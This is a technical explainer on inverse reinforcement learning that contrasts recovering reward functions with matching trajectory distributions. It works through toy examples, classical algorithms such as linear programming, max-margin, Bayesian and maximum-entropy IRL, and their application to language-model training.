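# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions versus matching trajectory distributions

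## Two aims: explaining behaviour by a reward, or reproducing it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward from examples of behaviour. The reward is a numerical score that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. The inverse problem arises when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. For example, a good driver balances speed, following distance and lane changes without assigning weights to them. Early applications included predicting taxi drivers' routes and planning the footsteps of four-legged robots. More recent work applies the same methods to large language models.

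Recovering a reward and reproducing behaviour are separate aims, although they share most of their mathematics. Researchers often don't want the reward for its own sake. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) noted that researchers judged many of these algorithms by how well the resulting system acted, and asked why anyone should then learn a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) at all. If the goal is to imitate the examples, a system can be trained to do that directly.

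### States, actions and trajectories

Both aims use the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in a *state* and takes an *action*, and the environment produces the next state. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the physics of the room determines the next temperature. A *reward* scores one step. In this example, it is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over all steps, sometimes with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

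A *trajectory*, or rollout, is one complete sequence of states and actions. Each policy gives every possible trajectory a probability, and these probabilities together form its *trajectory distribution*:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = P(s_0)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\;P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. The remaining factors alternate between the probability of the action under the policy $\pi$ and the probability of the next state under the environment's dynamics. Training changes only the policy.

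A more compact description is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The expected return of a policy is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward of this form. Dividing each entry of the measure by the total for its state recovers the policy, but only in states the policy reaches. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that policies with equal occupancy measures visit the same states and act the same way in them. They may still differ in other states. For example, someone who never lets the room fall below 60°F doesn't show what to do at 40°F.

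### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. This makes it a policy, but there are two ways to define an action.

In the *token view*, the state is the text so far and each token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the transition as concatenation, so the next state is always the old text followed by the new token. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the next token is "is", the next state can only be "The color of the sky is". A robot's designer rarely knows the environment this well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that lacks only a reward, which someone has to construct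 from data.

In the *response view*, the prompt is the only state and the whole response is a single action, which makes the、task a one-step problem, or bandit. *Back to Basics* (2024) justifies this simplification on the grounds that each token leads to exactly one next state, so keeping only the prompt and the finished response loses no information. *CPGD* (2025) calls the two formulations token-level and response-level. Both describe the same model, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many training pipelines mix them. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns a reward from people's comparisons of responses, fits that reward to whole responses and then optimises the model token by token.

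A toy case shows both views. There is one prompt, and every response has two tokens, each a or b. The *demonstrator*, the person or model whose behaviour serves as the example, chooses a as the first token 60% of the time and repeats the first token 75% of the time. The response probabilities are therefore 0.45 for aa, 0.15 for ab, 0.10 for ba and 0.30 for bb.

In the token view, the demonstrator's policy consists of three probabilities: 0.6 for opening with a, 0.75 for a after a, and 0.75 for b after b. In the response view, it consists of the probabilities of the four responses. Without discounting, the occupancy measure assigns 0.6 to opening with a and 0.45 to following it with another a, which is also the probability of the response aa. A state in text generation always contains its own history, so only one path leads to it, and the occupancy measure and the trajectory distribution therefore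 contain the same information.

### Measuring the mismatch between two distributions

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. With the demonstrator as $P$ and the policy as $Q$, it is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrator's samples. With the policy first, it is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's samples. As Lambert explains, the forward direction penalises a policy for giving little probability to what the other distribution often produces, and the reverse direction penalises it for producing what the other distribution rarely does.

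A policy that always answers aa, the demonstrator's most common response, has a reverse KL divergence from the demonstrator of $\log(1/0.45)$, about 0.80. Its forward KL divergence is infinite because the demonstrator sometimes gives the other three responses and the policy never does. For a policy that gives all four responses equal probability, the two divergences are nearly equal, at 0.15 forward and 0.16 reverse.

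The two divergences also need different data. Samples from the demonstrator are enough to train on the forward divergence, but the reverse divergence requires the demonstrator's probability for each response the policy generates. These probabilities are available when the demonstrator is another language model, but not when it is a human.

### Three training procedures

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts with demonstrated responses, raising the probability of each demonstrated token given the tokens before it. In robotics this is called behaviour cloning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model. The two differ only by the demonstrator's entropy, or randomness, which training cannot change. In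 the toy case, with enough demonstrations, SFT arrives at 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75.

During SFT the model sees only the demonstrator's text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result in which the bound on expected mistakes grows with the square of the trajectory's length. The bound grows only linearly if training uses states the policy reaches and the demonstrator labels them with the right action. How much this matters for text is less clear. Zeng and colleagues cite a newer analysis in which behaviour cloning keeps its guarantees on long problems if training minimises the loss exactly, which is not possible with neural networks.

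*Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty* is on-policy: it uses responses sampled from the model now in training. A reward scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, usually the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, in which the measured reward goes on rising while the text gets worse. Lambert's examples include repeated text and sudden switches of language. The problem has an exact solution:

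$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward. Dividing by the *partition function* $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. With real text the sum has far too many terms to compute, so training only approximates $\pi^*$. Lambert also shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. This kind of reinforcement learning is therefore already a form of distribution matching, and the reward and reference policy together define its target.

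*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, is a common way to carry out this training. For each prompt, the model samples a group of responses and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage, which applies to every token of the response. Training then raises the probability of tokens in above-average responses and lowers it for tokens in below-average ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a KL penalty penalises divergence from the reference policy.

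Suppose that in the toy case an automatic check gives 1 to a response that repeats its first token and 0 to any other, and that the group is aa, aa, bb and ba. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first three responses each get an advantage of about 0.58 and ba gets −1.73. If all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero and the reward would not have affected the update. Older methods train a second network to predict how well a partial response will turn out. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each response with the group's mean.

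### What each aim produces

*Reward recovery* takes demonstrations and outputs a function that scores steps or responses. People intend to reuse this function to train a different model, to guide behaviour in situations outside the demonstrations, or to rank candidate responses before a user sees one. A recovered reward succeeds if it works well in those new uses.

*Distribution matching* outputs a policy whose trajectories should have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, or another distribution that the designer has chosen. Training may use a reward, such as the score of a discriminator (a second model that learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's samples), but that reward can be discarded once the policy matches the target distribution. The policy is tested by comparing its samples with samples from that distribution.

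In the toy case, distribution matching produces only the numbers 0.6, 0.75 and 0.75. We can't tell from them whether the demonstrator answers ba one time in ten on purpose or by mistake, and a matched policy does it just as often either way. The numbers can also be wrong when data is limited. Twenty demonstrations have about a 12% chance of containing no ba, and a policy that matched such a sample exactly would never produce it. Ho and Ermon reject exact matching in large environments for this reason, since most state-action pairs never appear in the data.

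Reward recovery needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. If the demonstrator always maximises its return, all four responses must have the same reward, because it uses all four, and the recovered reward is useless. A more informative assumption is that the demonstrator follows the formula for $\pi^*$, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 0.25. One reward that fits under this assumption gives 0.41 for opening with a and 1.10 for repeating the first token. The last two columns of the table show the results of training on this reward in two new settings, one with $\beta$ halved and the other with a different reference policy, which opens with b 80% of the time and picks its second token at random.

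| Response | Demonstrator | Recovered reward | Policy with β halved | Policy from the other reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| ab | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ba | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| bb | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |

Halving $\beta$ gives a policy that favours aa more strongly than the demonstrator did. Starting from the other reference policy gives a policy that mostly answers bb. These policies don't reproduce the demonstrator and aren't meant to.

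In a case this small, the matched policy would have been just as useful as the reward. The recovered reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities plus a constant, so anyone with the matched policy could have computed the whole table. The difference appears when the task changes, for example to responses of three tokens. The demonstrator never produced a third token, so matching its two-token responses doesn't constrain the third. The reward can extend to the new task if it gives 1.10 to each token that repeats the previous one. Training on it, again with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks every token at random, gives a policy that opens with token a 60% of the time and repeats the previous token 75% of the time at both later steps. The demonstrator might not have done the same, since many rewards fit the same four probabilities but disagree about the third token.

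## Classical inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a short 1998 paper. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) lists the inputs he specified: measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances and of what it senses, and a model of its environment. LessWrong's page on the subject lists two of Russell's motives: nobody can observe the rewards of humans and animals directly, and a machine that learns a task from demonstrations might do better if it first learned the demonstrator's reward.

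The proposal depends on the claim that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) calls the founding presupposition of reinforcement learning. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor of three squares always moves right, pushing against the wall once it reaches the end. Its policy needs an entry for every square, but a reward of 1 for the last square and 0 elsewhere would explain all three entries. If someone swapped the robot's controls, so that "right" moved it left, the old policy would fail, but training on the same reward would produce a new policy that works.

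### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the demonstrator's policy is optimal and characterised all the rewards that would make it so. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition for a finite set of states, with a reward that depends only on the state. Let $r$ be the list of rewards, $P_*$ the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, and $P_a$ the same table for some other action $a$. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of the next one:

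$$v = r + \gamma P_* v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = (I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r$$

The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a next state of higher value. This means that $P_* v \ge P_a v$ in every state, and substituting for $v$ gives

$$(P_* - P_a)(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

In the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and "left" as the only other action, this amounts to one condition per square:

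$$0.1r_2 + 0.9r_3 \ge r_1, \qquad 1.9r_3 \ge r_1 + 0.9r_2, \qquad r_3 \ge r_2$$

The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) meet all three, as does (−1, −1, 0), which penalizes the robot for every step it spends short of the end. The rewards (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) also pass. The all-zero reward passes in every problem because it makes the left side of the inequality zero. Under it every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this solution degenerate because it justifies any behaviour. Some current work, such as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), studies the whole set of rewards that fit.

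### Choosing one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell chose a single reward from this set using two preferences. The demonstrator's action should beat the next-best action by a wide margin, and the reward should be zero in most states. Their method maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[(P_* v)_s - \max_{a}\,(P_a v)_s\Big] - \lambda \sum_s |r_s|$$

subject to the inequality above and a limit $r_{\max}$ on the size of each reward. Without the limit, doubling the reward would double the margin indefinitely. The problem is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method prefers a sparse reward.

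The margins in the corridor add up to $3.8r_3 - 1.8r_2 - 2r_1$. With $r_{\max} = 1$, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives (−1, −1, 1), setting it to 3 gives (0, 0, 1), and setting it to 4 gives all zeros. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a cutoff for $\lambda$ above which the solution is the zero reward, and suggest searching for a value just below it. The robot's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the choice between these rewards depends entirely on the designer's preferences. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead chooses the reward under which the demonstrator most outperforms a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

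Ng and Russell also treated problems with too many states to list. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions and checked the inequality only at a sample of states. When they had only trajectories and not the full policy, they alternated between finding a reward under which the demonstrator does better than every policy found so far and computing the best policy for that reward, which they then added to the comparison. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this last algorithm as not very practical but an important first step.

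The paper's first test used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right one, the only square with a reward. 30% of the agent's moves go in a random direction. In the mountain-car task, a car has to reach the top of a hill and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it does. The algorithm had to build the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. In the public reimplementation *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5 reports recovering a close approximation of the true reward in the grid and its general structure in the mountain-car task.

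A third test used a continuous version of the grid, with 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps for each policy. According to a slide deck on *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the best policy for the recovered reward disagreed with the truly optimal one 3% to 10% of the time but earned about as much of the true reward. The test evaluated that policy in the same environment where the demonstrator had acted, so it did not check whether the recovered reward transfers to other environments.

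Zhu and colleagues applied the linear programme to a 16 × 16 grid, giving it the complete optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the two were proportional), and its optimal policy chose the same action as the original policy in 94% of states. They also point out that the assumption of optimality can fail when a demonstrator pursues one goal after another, because the behaviour may not fit any single reward. The programme then tends to return all zeros. To handle this, they split the trajectory where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each part.

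### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng kept the alternation between guessing a reward and computing its best policy, but they did not require the guesses to be right. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, measurable properties of a state with values between 0 and 1:

$$r^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$$

In driving, one feature might be 1 during a collision and another might be 1 in the middle lane. Nobody tells the algorithm the weights $w^*$, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected return is then

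$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^*(s_t)\Big] = w^* \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature along its trajectories. It is a compressed form of the occupancy measure, and the two are identical when every state-action pair has its own feature.

Suppose that a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then

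$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because the weights are constrained so that $w^*$ has length at most 1. The argument works for any weights the constraint allows, so the policy earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator under every reward in the class, and the algorithm doesn't have to find the true one. Abbeel and Ng, whose work brought matching into inverse reinforcement learning, note that their guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

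Their *max-margin* algorithm finds such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, that put the demonstrator's return ahead of every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t \le \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

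The designer can then inspect the policies and choose one, or compute the mixture whose feature expectations come closest to the demonstrator's. With a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

The two-token example from the previous section illustrates the algorithm. The first feature records whether a response starts with a, and the second records whether its second token repeats the first. The demonstrator's feature expectations are 0.6 and 0.75, respectively. The algorithm starts from a policy that always answers bb.

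| Responses found so far | Margin $t$ | Weights (opens with a, repeats) | Best response for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 0.65 | 0.92, −0.38 | ab |
| bb, ab | 0.25 | 0.71, 0.71 | aa |
| bb, ab, aa | 0 | none | none |

The closest mixture produces bb 40% of the time, aa 35% and ab 25%. It matches the demonstrator's averages on both features exactly, so it has the same return under any weighting of the features. But it never produces ba, which the demonstrator produces 10% of the time. The first weights penalised repetition, although the reward recovered earlier from the demonstrator's probabilities assigned it 1.10. Many other mixtures match the same two averages, and maximum-entropy methods later provided a principle for choosing among them.

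Step 2 requires solving a quadratic programme, as does training a support vector machine (a standard classifier). The *projection* algorithm avoids this. It keeps only the best mixture so far, as a single point, and draws a line from it to the newest policy's feature expectations. The point on that line nearest to the demonstrator becomes the new mixture, and the direction from there to the demonstrator gives the next weights. After the same three responses, the projection algorithm is still 0.04 away from the demonstrator and may need further rounds.

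Both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

for $k$ features. When the algorithm has to estimate $\mu_E$ from examples, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrated trajectories is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Neither number grows with the number of states, but the second is very conservative. With 15 features, it would take about 19,000 trajectories to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. The guarantee also weakens if the features miss something the demonstrator cares about, because the possible loss then grows in proportion to the largest error in the reward.

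Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region and rewards in a few of them. The algorithm came close to the demonstrator's return after a handful of demonstrated trajectories. A baseline that copied the demonstrator's action in states seen in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. The test favoured the algorithm because the features could represent the true reward exactly and the algorithm could compute the best policy for any reward it tried.

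### The driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng also built a highway simulator in which the learner's car travels at 56 miles per hour, faster than all other traffic. It can move to any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The 15 features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style and then picked a policy by inspection.

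The learned policies reproduced every style, including the dangerous ones. In the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the driver and the learned policy both spent 60% of the time in that lane and had a negligible number of collisions. In the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the policy. Some features matched less closely. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the policy spent only 32%.

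The weights also mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the nice style and a positive one for the nasty style, although the theory gives no guarantees about the weights. The experiment had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could compare only feature expectations and videos. They also chose the policy by eye, so the result is more a demonstration than a measurement.

### A probability for every reward

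Ramachandran and Amir still aimed to recover rewards but did not seek a single answer. Their method starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward before any demonstration, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it based on the demonstrator's actions. The result is a *posterior*, a distribution over rewards.

The update requires a model of how the demonstrator acts on a reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise its return, follows a policy that stays the same over time, and chooses better actions more often:

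$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a;r)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a';r)\right)}$$

$Q^*(s,a;r)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. The demonstrator acts at random when $\alpha$ is zero and almost never makes a mistake when $\alpha$ is very large. In a one-step problem, the demonstrator's policy follows the formula for $\pi^*$ from the previous section, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$ and a uniform reference policy.

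Under this assumption, the zero reward no longer automatically fits whatever behaviour we observe. Suppose we see the corridor robot move right once from each square. Under the zero reward both directions are equally likely, so the three moves have probability 0.125. Under the reward (0, 0, 1), with $\alpha = 1$, their probability is 0.42. The evidence therefore favours the second reward by a factor of more than three. An occasional move to the left would rule out the second reward under Ng and Russell's inequality, but here it would only lower that factor.

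When several rewards predict the same actions, the prior determines which is most probable. The rewards (5, 5, 6) and (0, 0, 1) explain the robot's moves equally well, but a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero in each state, favours (0, 0, 1). Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the demonstrator's full policy is known and optimal, the most probable reward under this prior is the one Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. The algorithm's sparsity penalty thus amounts to a prior belief that most states have little reward. Other priors suit other tasks. For planning towards a goal, a suitable prior favours a few very high rewards. Choosing a good prior is difficult, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) argues that the most popular one in the literature is biased.

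To act on the posterior, an agent can average the rewards and follow the optimal policy for that average. This policy has the highest expected return over the whole posterior because expected return is linear in the reward. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the average with a random walk through possible rewards, which is more likely to move to rewards with higher posterior probability. They recompute the optimal policy only when a step makes the current one suboptimal.

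Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. This put Ng and Russell's algorithm at a disadvantage, since it assumes optimal behaviour. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones, and its policies lost less return. In a second test, on simulated adventure games, a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states did better than priors that treated each state separately. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well a recovered reward would work for a learner whose actions have different effects from the demonstrator's, as with the corridor robot with swapped controls.

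## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many trajectory distributions can match a demonstrator's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever mixture the search happens to reach. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so any other choice would favour some trajectories with no basis in the features.

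The rule also has a formal justification. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Forecasting with the highest-entropy of these distributions minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

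### From entropy to a reward

The derivation is simplest when every action has a single, known outcome. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along the trajectory $\tau$, and $\mu_E$ the demonstrator's average of these totals. The problem is to maximise

$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\phi(\tau) = \mu_E, \quad \sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$$

The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, here $\theta$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability:

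$$-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \mu_E\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot\phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}$$

where the partition function $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(\tau))$ over all trajectories. The original problem contained no reward, but the multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights, and $\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes a trajectory $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely. This is the formula for $\pi^*$ from the first section, applied to whole trajectories with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference.

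### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Substituting $p_\theta$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the weights alone:

$$g(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\mu_E$$

Minimising $g$ is the *dual* of the original problem, and its solution gives the right multipliers. Now suppose that we had started from the formula for $p_\theta$ and looked for the weights that make $N$ demonstrations most probable. Their average log-likelihood is

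$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\tau_i) = \theta\cdot\mu_E - \log Z(\theta) = -g(\theta)$$

Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood is therefore the same problem as matching features with maximum entropy. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\mu_E - \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)$$

which is the demonstrated feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If the demonstrator shows more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on that feature goes up. The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so gradient ascent can find the best weights. Once there, the features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on the return applies.

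In the two-token example, let the only feature be the number of times the token a appears in a response. The demonstrator's average is 1.15. With a weight of zero, all four responses are equally likely and the predicted average is 1, so the gradient is 0.15. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 moves the weight to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.263, and it converges to 0.302.

| Response | Count of a | Demonstrator | Fit to the count of a | Fit to "opens with a" and "repeats" |
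|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.45 | 0.331 | 0.45 |
| ab | 1 | 0.15 | 0.244 | 0.15 |
| ba | 1 | 0.10 | 0.244 | 0.10 |
| bb | 0 | 0.30 | 0.181 | 0.30 |

The model fitted to the count of a's reproduces the average of 1.15 exactly, but not the distribution. It has to give ab and ba the same probability because each contains one a, and it doesn't capture the demonstrator's tendency to repeat tokens. Its forward KL divergence from the demonstrator is 0.13, and more data won't reduce it.

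The last column uses the two features from the previous section, where the max-margin algorithm matched both averages with a mixture that never produced ba. The maximum-entropy distribution with the same averages is exactly the demonstrator's, and its weights match the reward recovered in the first section (0.41 and 1.10). Two features are enough here because this demonstrator repeats the first token 75% of the time, whichever token it is. With a separate reward for each response, the distribution would match any demonstrator's, because the feature expectations would be the response probabilities.

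With limited data, using fewer features can help. Suppose 20 demonstrations consist of 11 aa, 3 ab, 6 bb and no ba. Separate rewards would push the probability of ba towards zero. The two-feature fit gives it 4.5%, the product of the share of demonstrations that open with b (30%) and the share that don't repeat (15%). Ziebart and colleagues also allow for uncertain averages by requiring only an approximate match, which is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights, much like the sparsity penalty in Ng and Russell's linear programme.

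The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as neural networks. Gleave and Toyer note that the maximum-entropy justification does not hold for such rewards, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Backward and forward passes

Computing the gradient means averaging features over all trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working through the states in two passes:

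1. In the *backward pass*, set $Z_s = 1$ for every state at the final step. Then move back one step at a time, computing $Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,Z_{s'}$ for each action and $Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$ for each state.
2. Give each action the probability $\pi(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
3. In the *forward pass*, begin with the probabilities $D_0(s)$ of the starting states and compute $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$.
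4. Add up the visits to each state, multiply by its features to get the predicted expectations, and adjust $\theta$ along the gradient.

$Z_s$ is the sum of the exponentiated returns of all continuations from state $s$. In the fit to the count of a, each a multiplies a continuation's exponentiated return by $e^{0.302} = 1.353$, and each b multiplies it by 1. $Z_s$ is therefore 2.353 after either first token and $2.353^2 = 5.54$ at the start, and the probability of a at each step is 1.353/2.353, or 0.575.

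Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that these passes give only approximate gradients when outcomes are random, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most public implementations had copied the approximation. Snoswell and colleagues developed an exact algorithm that also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and it recovered rewards better in their experiments.

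### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, one per possible transition at an intersection. Its 22 features counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on 20% of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

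Each trip has its own destination and so its own decision process, but all trips share one set of weights. The model therefore had to predict routes to places that the training data might not include. To save time, the researchers considered only a limited set of reasonable routes for each trip.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of real routes |
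|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning looks for weights that rank the demonstrated routes above the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir's action-based model assigns probabilities to single actions. The maximum-entropy model beat the action-based model by only about one to three percentage points on the first two measures, but it gave a typical real route about 2.9 times as much probability.

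The two models distribute probability differently among alternatives. Suppose that three equally good routes lead from A to B. One splits off at the first junction, and the other two share a road that forks later. The action-based model gives the first route 50% and the other two 25% each, because it divides probability equally between equally good actions at each junction. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. The return trip from B to A has different junctions, so the action-based probabilities change even though the routes are the same.

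Unlike a single best route, the distribution over routes also makes it possible to use Bayes' theorem to calculate probabilities for a driver's destination from the first part of the trip.

### When outcomes are random

In the taxi model, a driver who turns left always ends up on the same street. For environments where luck matters, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the exponentiated return by the probability of each random outcome:

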